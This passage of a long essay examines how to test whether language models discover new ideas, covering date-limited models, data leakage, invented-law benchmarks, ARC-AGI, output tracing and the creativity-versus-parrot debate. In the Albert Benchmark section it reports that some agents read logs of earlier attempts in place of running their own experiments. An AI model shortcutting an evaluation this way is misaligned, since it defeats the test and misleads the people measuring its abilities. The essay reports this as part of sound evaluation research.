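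GPT-1900 had to reason about why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for such evidence. A version rewarded for its physics reasoning during reinforcement learning scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and the card names a later version as the best. The card doesn't define the scale or reproduce any answers, so the score can't show how close GPT-1900 came to quantum theory. The task was also only to explain why the old theory fails, which physicists could do for years before they had a replacement.

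The card's examples of evidence are the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay, none of which leads directly to relativity. *GPT-1905*, by mhla, describes a sister model trained on about 40 billion pre-1905 tokens. Its corpus covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. The card reports no physics score.

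### Hints from people who know the answer

Anyone who writes a prompt for such a test already knows what was later discovered. Suppose physicists in 1900 had 200 unexplained observations, and three of them pointed to quantum theory. There are more than 1.3 million ways to choose three from 200, so a prompt that presents only the right three removes much of the search that the discovery required.

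Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this effect by 1905, and experimenters first confirmed it directly in 1938. The question would therefore give away part of Einstein's answer.

Testers could avoid some of this hindsight by taking their questions from the period. In a lecture in April 1900, Lord Kelvin named two "clouds" over physics, the failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether and a problem with how heat energy is shared among molecules. The first led to relativity and the second to quantum theory. If a prompt quoted his whole lecture, the only hindsight would be in the choice of Kelvin, since other eminent physicists worried about other things.

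Rewards during training can also leak hints about the answer. A grader has to recognize a good explanation of the photoelectric effect to reward it, and modern graders have learned the accepted theory from textbooks. Their rewards could steer a model toward that theory even if its corpus contained no text from after it was proposed.

### Small leaks and small models

Even a low rate of leaks matters for this test, because one good paragraph on relativity could give away the answer. If one token in 10,000 of TypewriterLM's corpus came from after 1913, the leaked text would fill 54 books of 100,000 tokens each. Luo and colleagues found faulty dates in long-running series, which include scientific journals. A quiz on general history might miss leaked physics, so testers should also check whether a model can describe the discovery before they show it any evidence.

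The models are also weak. On the harder of two sets of grade-school science questions, GPT-1900 got 23.9 percent right, TypewriterLM 27.9 percent and Talkie 35.6 percent. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25 percent right. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 51.6 percent.

Some of the gap between old and modern models comes from the style of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent. Much of the rest probably comes from poor transcription of scanned texts. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 percent. Better transcription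 software exists, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

A failure by a model this weak is almost no evidence about language models in general. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that language models can or can't make such discoveries. If they can, a small one has a 2 percent chance of passing on its merits, and in either case there is a 1 percent chance that leaked text lets it pass. A failure would lower the probability that they can from 50 percent to only 49.5 percent, while a success would raise it to 75 percent. Halving the risk of a leak would make a success more convincing, but only stronger models would make a failure more informative. In April, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

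### One discovery, several routes

A test that accepts only the historical answer may reject other good answers. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg formulated quantum mechanics with tables of numbers, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger formulated it with waves. The two theories looked so different that Schrödinger had to prove they were equivalent, so a judge who had only Heisenberg's paper could easily have marked Schrödinger's theory wrong.

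Accepting any formally equivalent theory solves that problem, but if equivalence means making the same predictions, a model could pass by repeating Lorentz's work, which was in print before Einstein's. Lorentz's theory, with corrections that Henri Poincaré made in 1905, makes the same measurable predictions as special relativity but keeps the ether, which Einstein discarded. To exclude it, the judges would have to say in advance that abandoning the ether is part of the discovery, which raises the problem of levels of description again.

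*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a test can reject most of the workable solutions models produce if it accepts only the published approach. The study turned the abstracts of 1,214 papers from a machine-learning conference into problem statements without solutions, then gave them to models whose training data ended before the submission deadline. One model proposed a solution and another criticized it until it passed. A third model call judged that over 70 percent of the problems received a feasible and complete solution, but under 19 percent received one that matched the published approach.

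In a separate study with newer papers, 20 researchers compared the models' solutions with the published ones without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged the model's solution more likely to solve the problem 73.5 percent of the time. However, they judged descriptions of the methods without running them, so their preferences don't establish whether the methods work.

Mishra and colleagues take the low match rate as evidence of problem-solving rather than recall. The models rarely reproduced the published solution, but a different solution may come from another paper, as Gupta and Pruthi found with disguised research proposals. The models also did poorly when a solution required an analogy from another field, which is the kind of step the Einstein test is about.

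### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after 1904 would be far cheaper. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested such instructions on three models. In one test, they asked whether a named historical event had ever occurred. They set the cutoff up to nine years before the event, so the right answer was "No". With a basic instruction, Llama 3.3 answered correctly 72 percent of the time. The best prompt, which had it restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before that date, raised this to 89.5 percent.

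The models were worse at ignoring knowledge that bears on a question only indirectly. For example, a model with a cutoff in 2019 should not let the pandemic affect its forecast of air travel in 2020. On multiple-choice questions of this kind, GPT-4o answered 50.5 percent correctly with the basic instruction and 66.4 percent with the best prompt. When Asai and colleagues told it to think step by step, its accuracy fell to 25.1 percent. They suspect that longer reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff.

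Rediscovering relativity would require very long reasoning about facts that are closely linked to the answer. Newer models may follow the instruction better, but a model that never mentions Einstein may still be using what it learned from him to decide which ideas to pursue. In a related approach, an earlier version of *AInstein* presented landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. Removing the terms makes the answer harder to recognize, but it is still in the training data.

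In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) also prefer limiting a model's training data by date over having it role-play. They used Talkie to study how people today view the past, and they list conditions that apply to the Einstein test too. The date limit has to hold in the finished system, including its post-training, and the experiment's design must not produce the results. Comparing a date-limited model fairly with a modern one is difficult, because no available pair differs only in cutoff. For example, Talkie and its web-trained twin also differ in the quality and subjects of their training text.

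### Worlds with invented laws

If researchers invent the laws of a world, they can test the strongest models without limiting their training. *NewtonBench* (2025) alters known physical laws to create 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and agents have to discover the altered laws by experimenting in a simulation. It reports that the 11 models tested show a clear but fragile ability to discover them. Altered laws have a weakness as a test of novelty, though. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a model could start from Newton's formula and change the exponent.

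In June 2026, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the Albert Benchmark, a test with less familiar laws. Rowstron and Chadha, who describe it in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), designed it in response to the objection that models trained on a probability distribution can only find simple variations on rules they have seen. They built five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules that would be completely atypical on Earth.

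Albert is a set of model-based agents. One makes initial observations with three to six simulated instruments. Another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third picks which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. They repeat this for up to 24 hours and then submit a theory. Two models count how many of the hidden rules the theory contains, and people check many of the results.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and there were some that no model found.

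The scoring is generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world and counted only the best run, so a model that found one, one and four rules would get credit for four. They also did not subtract points for false rules. Still, a model can't have memorized a rule that exists only in an unpublished simulation, so if the rules really are unlike familiar ones, the results are good evidence against the claim that models can find only what they have read.

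Outsiders can't check that, because Rowstron and Chadha withhold the rules to keep them out of future training data. In another version of the text, *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, they ask whether worlds made with the help of models might favor models. A model asked to invent strange laws may invent the kind that a similar model would guess.

An answer that is absent from the training data may still be available somewhere else. In early runs, some agents found logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha regard this as sensible behavior for an agent whose goal is to solve the problem, but it meant the test measured file searching instead of discovery, so they then isolated the runs from one another.

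### Puzzles that the developers haven't seen

Even when a test item is absent from a system's training data, developers may have built the solution into the system. After Lake and Baroni published their command language, other researchers who knew the test commands designed specialized methods that solved them, although the systems had not been trained on those commands.

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished two standards. A system meets the weaker one if it handles situations it has not encountered. The stronger one, which he calls developer-aware generalization, requires the situations to be new to its developers as well. A chess program whose programmers supplied its opening moves benefits from their experience, even if it has learned nothing from games itself.

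Chollet designed the puzzles now called ARC-AGI to test for this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ between puzzles, and the organizers keep the final test puzzles private. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, instead requires agents to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. These are small games with no stated rules or goal.

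Systems have improved very quickly on both versions. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. Four teams passed 85 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, the best competition entry scored 72.56 percent. Commercial models, which the organizers test separately, did as follows:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's own setup |
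|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's setup lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent for its predecessor in the standard setup, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect of setup on scores for the earlier GPT-5.6. A low score in the standard setup may therefore mean that a model forgot what it had worked out, not that it couldn't handle something new.

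The competition entries run offline, so they can't look anything up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents test hypotheses with short series of moves and record the confirmed rules in files. The system does no training on the test games, so it must have learned each game's particular rules by playing.

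By Chollet's stronger standard, the success is harder to interpret. Developers have not seen the private puzzles, but they have studied hundreds of public ones and spent years building systems for this format. Frieder attributes the entry's results to many complementary choices in design and training. Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on some of a benchmark's problems can help with the rest. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, so a model can reach that score without web-scale training data.

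The scores show that these systems can work out rules they have not seen when the type of puzzle is familiar. The organizers are replacing the type of puzzle as well as the individual puzzles. Faisal reports that they plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Researchers can also leave the training data unchanged and search it after the model has answered. OLMoTrace finds runs of words that an answer shares with an OLMo model's training text, keeps the longest and least common, and shows the documents that contain them, starting with the most relevant to the answer. The search takes seconds and works for any answer, including ones that no one planned as a test.

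Finding no match in the training data is weaker evidence of novelty than controlling what goes into it. If a model explains relativity in its own words, OLMoTrace may match only stock phrases, even though the corpus contains thousands of accounts of the theory. Limiting the corpus to text written before relativity would, if the limit worked, exclude all those accounts, however they were worded.

When asked about the International Labour Organization, TypewriterLM generated the claim that a conference in Washington had established the organization in 1919, six years after the model's cutoff. It was very unlikely to produce both the place and the year by chance, so later text had almost certainly leaked into the training data. Luo and colleagues had the entire corpus but had not yet found the source. If the answer had been a scientific idea, someone could have mistaken it for an original one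 because no source had been found.

The two methods work well together because a date limit greatly reduces the number of possible sources, and a search can then check for remaining leaks, as it did for Czechoslovakia.

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Date-limited model | Learning the answer from later text in any wording, if the limit holds | Leaked documents, and hints in prompts, rewards or post-training |
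| Telling a modern model to forget | Nothing for certain | Use of later knowledge, especially in long reasoning |
| Problems newer than the training data | Copying the published solution | Borrowing from other papers, and early drafts of the solution |
| Worlds with invented laws | Memory of those particular laws | Laws that resemble known ones, and answers left in accessible files |
| Private puzzles | Memory of those particular puzzles, by the system or its developers | Practice on similar puzzles |
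| Tracing outputs | Verbatim copying of long passages from the text searched | Paraphrase, translation and text outside the search |

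## Whether "creative" and "parrot" are judged by the same standard

People who accept the same measurements still disagree about whether models are creative. One person points to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and another to a model that keeps naming a gray horse Silver Mist. Both describe real behavior, so they may be using different standards. Writing out each argument step by step helps show where they disagree.

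### What the parrots were meant to show

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the costs and risks of ever larger language models. Their concerns included energy use, biases in web text and the danger that readers would take a model's output for the words of someone accountable. Their argument about parrots has roughly five steps:

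1. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings.
2. A language model's training data contains only forms.
3. The model therefore has no access to meaning. No intention to communicate and no model of the world or the reader lies behind its text.
4. People interpret fluent text as if someone meant something by it.
5. The coherence they find in a model's text is therefore their own contribution.

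They conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning.

The word "stitching" may be why many people remember this as a claim about novelty. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Bender also explained the metaphor as fitting together what a model has seen in its training data. But a text stitched together from old pieces is usually new as a whole, and none of the five steps concerns newness. Bender told the University of Washington that a model's text "has no communicative intent". A text can lack intent and still be new, as when a program picks words at random, and someone reciting a prayer can mean every word without saying anything new.

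Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning lies partly in its relations to other words. If so, form and meaning are less separate than the first step suggests. The second step was true of GPT-3, but many current models also train on images and on rewards for writing programs that work.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, because a system may be able to work out something about the world from forms alone. In "Emergent World Representations" (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Without being shown a board, the network developed a model of this very small world. Its internal activity came to encode which pieces were on which squares, and when the researchers edited that activity, the moves it predicted changed accordingly.

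The fourth and fifth steps fit a poem better than a computer program. A programmer can run a model's code without imagining that anyone meant something by it, and whether the code works doesn't depend on the reader.

A critic could extend Bender and colleagues' argument to novelty by adding the premise that a new idea requires someone who means it. On that view, a model could write new sentences but never have a new idea. Bender and colleagues did not rely on this premise, and it needs its own defense.

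### Can an imitator be novel and good at once?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, does make a claim about novelty. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports the argument he made in May 2026. He illustrates it with an old joke about a piece of research whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good. In steps:

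1. A system trained only to imitate produces outputs that resemble its examples.
2. When an output is good, that is usually thanks to the examples. When it is truly new, it goes beyond them.
3. Discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system has to generate options, test them and keep what works.
4. An ordinary generative model varies its outputs but doesn't evaluate them as it runs.
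5. It therefore can't tell which of its new outputs are good, and makes no discoveries.

The first step is harmless if "resemble" means "could have come from the same source". On that reading, the second step is too strong if it implies that no output is both new and good, because the toy model used to rebut the argument from loss minimization produced sentences that were both. Sutton seems to allow for such cases, since he says that novelty whose value goes unrecognized "flickers away and is lost". A more defensible claim is that a pure imitator can't reliably produce work that is both new and good.

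The evaluator in the third step need not be part of the model. Sutton himself gives the example of users who pick the best of several generated images. The discovery then belongs to the user and the model together. The fourth step no longer describes many leading models, which try, check and abandon approaches before they answer. If that counts as evaluation, few of these models are "ordinary" in Sutton's sense.

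Evaluation matters a great deal when good ideas are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's new ideas is good. A single idea then has a 0.1 percent chance of being good, but among 5,000 ideas the chance of at least one good one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent

If a model generates about 5,000 ideas, of which five are expected to be good, a perfect checker would accept only the good ones. A checker that also accepted 1 percent of the bad ideas would let through about 50 of them, so only about 9 percent of the accepted ideas would be good. Whether the same model appears to produce discoveries or noise therefore depends on the checker.

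Sutton accepts this consequence. He says several systems with such a loop are capable of "true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaGo, AlphaFold, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code. Claude Code runs on a language model, so he is not denying that language models can contribute to discoveries.

His argument remains strongest where nothing can check the output the way a proof checker checks a proof. In the study by Saakyan and colleagues, GPT-5 was much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context than at finding novel ones. A model with that weakness would struggle to tell which of its own inventions were good.

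### The leap to new axioms

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a different missing ability in *LLMs can't jump*. The paper uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases and results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a case or a new rule that would explain it. For example, someone who finds the street wet on a dry day might guess that a water pipe has burst.

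Zahavy argues that language models have learned induction and are quickly learning deduction, but can't make the abductive leap that produced general relativity. The table gives his main premises and a strong objection to each.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| General relativity needed new axioms, above all that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. | Physicists had long known that all bodies fall alike. On one description, Einstein made a principle out of a known fact. |
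| Induction could not supply the axioms, because Newton's theory fitted almost all the data. | A contradiction between two theories is also a sign of error, and Zahavy grants that a model could find one. |
| Deduction could not supply them, because it has to start from axioms. | A system could propose many sets of axioms and use deduction to reject the bad ones. |
| Einstein found them by imagining a physical experience, such as falling from a roof. | Max Planck introduced packets of energy in 1900 to justify a formula that fitted measurements, and later called it an act of desperation. |
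| Language models lack the sensory grounding to do the same. | People have described falling at great length, and nobody has shown that a description isn't enough. |

The second premise has good historical support. Experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. Reducing prediction errors alone would have given little reason to rethink space and time.

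The objection to the third premise depends on the size of the search. Even 100 candidate principles can form about 16 billion sets of seven, and the right principle may not be among the 100. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and even correct the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years, but could not come up with the assumptions.

Zahavy also writes that the ARC-AGI puzzles require an abductive leap, because a few examples are too little data for statistics. Since then, the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 has passed 90 percent, so by his own description AI systems can make some abductive leaps. His remaining claim concerns the imagined physical experience, which he says the puzzles leave out. He suggests that models that simulate the physical world could supply it.

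He restricts this proposal to the physical sciences, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute it, but an Einstein test with a much stronger date-limited model could refute it.

### Two arguments that models are creative

The first argument for creativity relies on people's judgments:

1. A creative idea is original and useful.
2. Ordinary readers' ratings measure both qualities.
3. Readers rate models' ideas above people's on both.
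4. At that task, models are therefore at least as creative as those people.

Liu, Dubova and colleagues provide good evidence for the third premise in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026). They asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for ten everyday products. In one condition, each product came with a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus for a backpack. In the other, they had to identify and address an unmet need. OpenAI's o3 rewrote all 2,800 ideas as short descriptions so that style would not reveal whether a person or a model had produced them. About 1,000 members of the public then scored the ideas from 1 to 5.

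With random inspiration, people's ideas scored an average of 2.93 for originality, compared with 3.02 for Llama 3.3, 3.76 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.83 for o3. The difference between Llama and people was too small to be reliable. Raters also found the models' ideas more useful overall, though less feasible. When no source of inspiration was given, all seven models scored higher than people for originality.

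The averages don't show that, in the top tenth of each group, people's ideas were slightly more original than the models'. But with random inspiration, the most original human ideas scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness. One person, inspired by a pickle, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. It scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. If we rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 and apply Kim and Runco's formula with equal weights, the desk gets about 0.23, while an idea scoring 3.5 on both scales would get 0.63.

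People also tended to borrow a source's appearance, while models borrowed its function, according to the first author's coding of the ideas. Given a pickle as the source for a car idea, several people suggested bumpy green paint, while models suggested a coating with tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches.

The first premise leaves out how the idea arose, which Runco and others consider essential. The second is weak as a claim that the ideas were historically new, because raters compare an idea with what they know, and nobody searched patents or product catalogs for the 2,800 ideas. Gupta and Pruthi found that even experts can miss borrowing when they only rate novelty. The third premise depends on who the people are, and these were online volunteers, not professional designers. Liu and colleagues also caution that poetry or humor might give different results.

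The second argument for creativity uses solved problems instead of ratings:

1. A correct solution to an open problem is new to the public record.
2. A solution that experts have long sought is valuable.
3. Whatever is both new and valuable is creative.
4. AI systems have produced such solutions.
5. Those systems have therefore been creative.

An "open" problem may have a forgotten solution, but that is very unlikely for the most famous ones. Critics of the Riemann proof can attack the second premise, since a proof that nobody understands is worth less to mathematicians than one they can use. People who judge creativity by the process behind it reject the third premise. The fourth holds for the 2026 proofs, but the "system" may include a proof checker, many attempts and an expert's guidance. In that case, the conclusion is that the whole system is creative, not necessarily the language model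 in it.

### One good answer or ten

Both arguments are based on judging outputs one at a time, but someone who reads a single answer can't tell whether the model gives everyone else the same one.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are by sending 100 real, open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They converted the 125,000 answers to numerical representations and compared them on a scale where unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79 percent of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers exceeded 0.8. For answers from two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models independently returned the same motto for a page about success and wealth, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

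Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a baseline, because answers to the same request share a subject and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. For example, metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief can be quite similar by this measure. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of all pairs exceeded that level. The convergence is therefore real, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

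The two groups also disagree about what the models wrote. In a two-dimensional plot of the answers, Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of metaphors for time, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label the metaphors in 2,150 answers from the original project. Rivers appeared in 90 percent of those answers and weaving in 3 percent. Rivers also appeared in about 80 percent of 750 answers from 15 newer models.

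To summarize such a distribution, Schaeffer and colleagues use an effective number:

effective number = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of comparison *i*. Ten equally common comparisons give an effective number of 10, while two with shares of 90 and 10 percent give only about 1.4. The effective number was 1.86 for the newer models' answers that offered a single metaphor.

Neither group measured how often people choose a river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, so people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small survey but suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

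*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) has a small human baseline, for which eight of the researchers answered 100 requests. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly that lives in the mountains, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five answers from GPT-4o were Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist.

Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with new names and the same plot doesn't count. They trained a classifier to apply this rule, and it agreed with human judgments on 79 percent of a small test set. Out of ten answers to each request, the average number of distinct ones was:

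| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 |

All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may score differently. The smallest was the most varied, but many of its answers were poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a utility that counts only distinct answers and gives later ones less weight, because a user may stop reading:

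utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × qualityᵢ

Here *k* is the number of answers, *p* is the chance that the user asks for another, and newᵢ is 1 if answer *i* differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and a user asks for three answers. One model gives the same poem three times, and its quality is 9 out of 10. Another gives three different poems, each with a quality of 6. The first model's utility is 9/2.44, or 3.7, and the second's is 6. If the user reads only one poem, the first model scores higher, 9 to 6.

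The excellent poem could also appear in no earlier document. The first model would then score high for the novelty of each output and low for diversity. A program that returned a random poem from a large anthology would score low for novelty and high for diversity, since nearly all its answers would differ but none would be new. High originality ratings therefore don't contradict the evidence that models' outputs are repetitive. Liu and colleagues themselves cite studies in which models' outputs were more alike than people's.

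Models can also give more varied answers than they do by default. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the diversity of the eight people. Asking for novel answers in the instructions helped only a little.

It is also unclear whether a model should be compared with one person or with many. A person asked ten times for the best car will probably name the same one every time, while ten people will name several. A model that repeats itself is just being consistent if it is counted as one author. But when it answers a million people, it takes the place of many authors, and its repetition reduces the variety of what people read.

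### Two identical poems

Suppose a little-known blog published the stanza about the tax audit, and two models later produced it word for word. The first model was trained on the blog and recalled the stanza. The second had no copy of the stanza in its training data and composed it by an extraordinary coincidence.

Anyone who judges only the product has to give both stanzas the same verdict, because they are equally funny and neither is new to the public record. The second is new to its maker, but readers couldn't tell that from the text.

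Sarkar (2023), in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, collects reasons to look beyond the product. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", a modern writer produces chapters identical to Cervantes's without copying them, and the narrator finds the new chapters far richer because of who wrote them and when. In computer science, quicksort and mergesort return the same sorted list, but programmers regard them as separate inventions because they sort it by different methods.

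In the sorting example, people can publish the method itself and compare it with earlier methods. Some disputes about process are therefore disputes about whether to judge the novelty of the list or of the method that produced it.

The difference between the two models also matters to people who care only about results, because how a model produced one output is evidence about what it will produce next. A model that recalled the stanza may be unable to write an equally good one about a dentist, while a model that composed it probably can. Researchers could also test the difference by removing the blog from the first model's corpus and retraining it. If the model had only recalled the stanza, it would almost certainly not write it again.

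This reason has much less force for a single finished work. Mathematicians can use a proof that is correct and new to the public record, whatever its origin. The origin still affects who deserves credit and whether the same system is likely to solve the next problem.

Some critics go further and require intention. Sarkar describes the computer scientist Alan Blackwell's argument that even a new, surprising and valuable output can't make a model creative, because calling the model creative would wrongly credit it with beliefs and goals. On this view, any creativity lies in what people do with the output, as when a fortune teller makes a story from randomly dealt cards. The view is consistent, but no improvement in the outputs could count against it, so it isn't a prediction about what models can write.

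### The claims side by side

The unit of comparison, the reference set and the threshold differ from one claim to the next.

| Claim | Unit | Reference set | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are stochastic parrots (Bender and colleagues) | The meaning behind a text | None, since the claim isn't about newness | Someone means something by the text |
| Imitators are not novel and good at once (Sutton) | An idea or result | The training examples | New, good and recognized as good |
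| Models can't leap to new theories (Zahavy) | The axioms of a theory | Existing theories and data | Neither induction nor deduction could supply them |
| Models' ideas are more original than people's (Liu and colleagues) | One product idea | What the raters know | A higher average rating |
| Models solve open problems | A result | The public record | Correct and previously unknown |
| Models repeat themselves and one another (Jiang and colleagues) | A set of answers | Other answers to the same request | An average similarity above 0.8 |
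| Models give fewer distinct answers than people (Zhang and colleagues) | A set of answers | The earlier answers in the set | A user would benefit from seeing both |

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once the standards are explicit. Some remain:

| Pair of claims | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models are parrots; models solve open problems | Compatible | A proof can be new and correct even if its maker means nothing by it. |
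| Imitators are not novel and good at once; models solve open problems | Compatible | Sutton exempts systems that test their results. |
| Models' ideas are more original; models repeat themselves | Compatible | Ideas can be original one at a time and still be alike. |
| Models can't leap to new theories; models' product ideas are more original | Compatible | A better backpack doesn't need new axioms. |
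| Imitators are not novel and good at once; models' ideas are more original | Conflict if "novel" means new to the raters | Raters found the models' ideas both more original and more useful. |
| Systems that test their results can make true discoveries; models can't leap to new theories | Conflict if "discoveries" include new axioms | Sutton's requirement is evaluation, while Zahavy also requires physical imagination. |
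| Metaphors for time form two clusters; they have one dominant comparison and many rare ones | Conflict | Both claims describe how the same kind of answers are distributed. |

Sutton's claim and the ratings would no longer conflict if "novel" meant absent from the training examples, because nobody has checked whether the product ideas appear there. The conflict would also weaken if most of the seven models turned out to fall under Sutton's exemption.

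### What is left when nobody says "creative"

In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides try to state their disagreement without using the word, and if they can't, the dispute was verbal.

Much of the dispute over whether models are creative or parrots comes from people judging the two words by different standards. Someone who calls models parrots because they don't mean what they write may agree about every output and every test result with someone who calls them creative because they prove theorems. The same is true of a critic who thinks creativity requires intention and an admirer who thinks it requires only a new and useful product. These people aren't necessarily holding machines to a different standard than humans, since each can apply their own standard to both.

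But several disagreements remain after the words "creative" and "parrot" are gone:

- **Meaning.** Researchers disagree about how much large models represent of the world that their text describes. The Othello network shows that training on forms alone can produce such a representation, but not how far that extends to medicine or grief.
- **New theories.** Sutton's account suggests that variation and evaluation could be enough, while Zahavy predicts that language models will fail without physical simulation. A clean Einstein test could support one of them.
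- **Variety.** Nobody has compared today's models with a large group of people who demonstrably wrote their own answers. The people who worry about a hivemind and those who doubt it expect different results.
- **Recall.** For closed models, outsiders can't tell how much of an ordinary answer depends on a few particular sources. Developers could find out much more by searching their own data.

Many arguments over the word "creative" are therefore only verbal, but the research is about more than words. These four questions have answers, which would change what people should expect from a model in a field where no program can check its work.

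Another part of the dispute is moral rather than verbal or factual. The Japanese manga industry has long tolerated fan art that reuses its characters. But Sarkar recounts that in October 2022, people who made AI pictures in the styles of well-known manga artists met fierce opposition, including death threats. Both practices borrow heavily from earlier work, so a lack of novelty can't explain why only one caused such anger. Artists who call a model a parrot may be objecting that a company used their drawings without permission or payment, and they could still object to that even if every picture were new.
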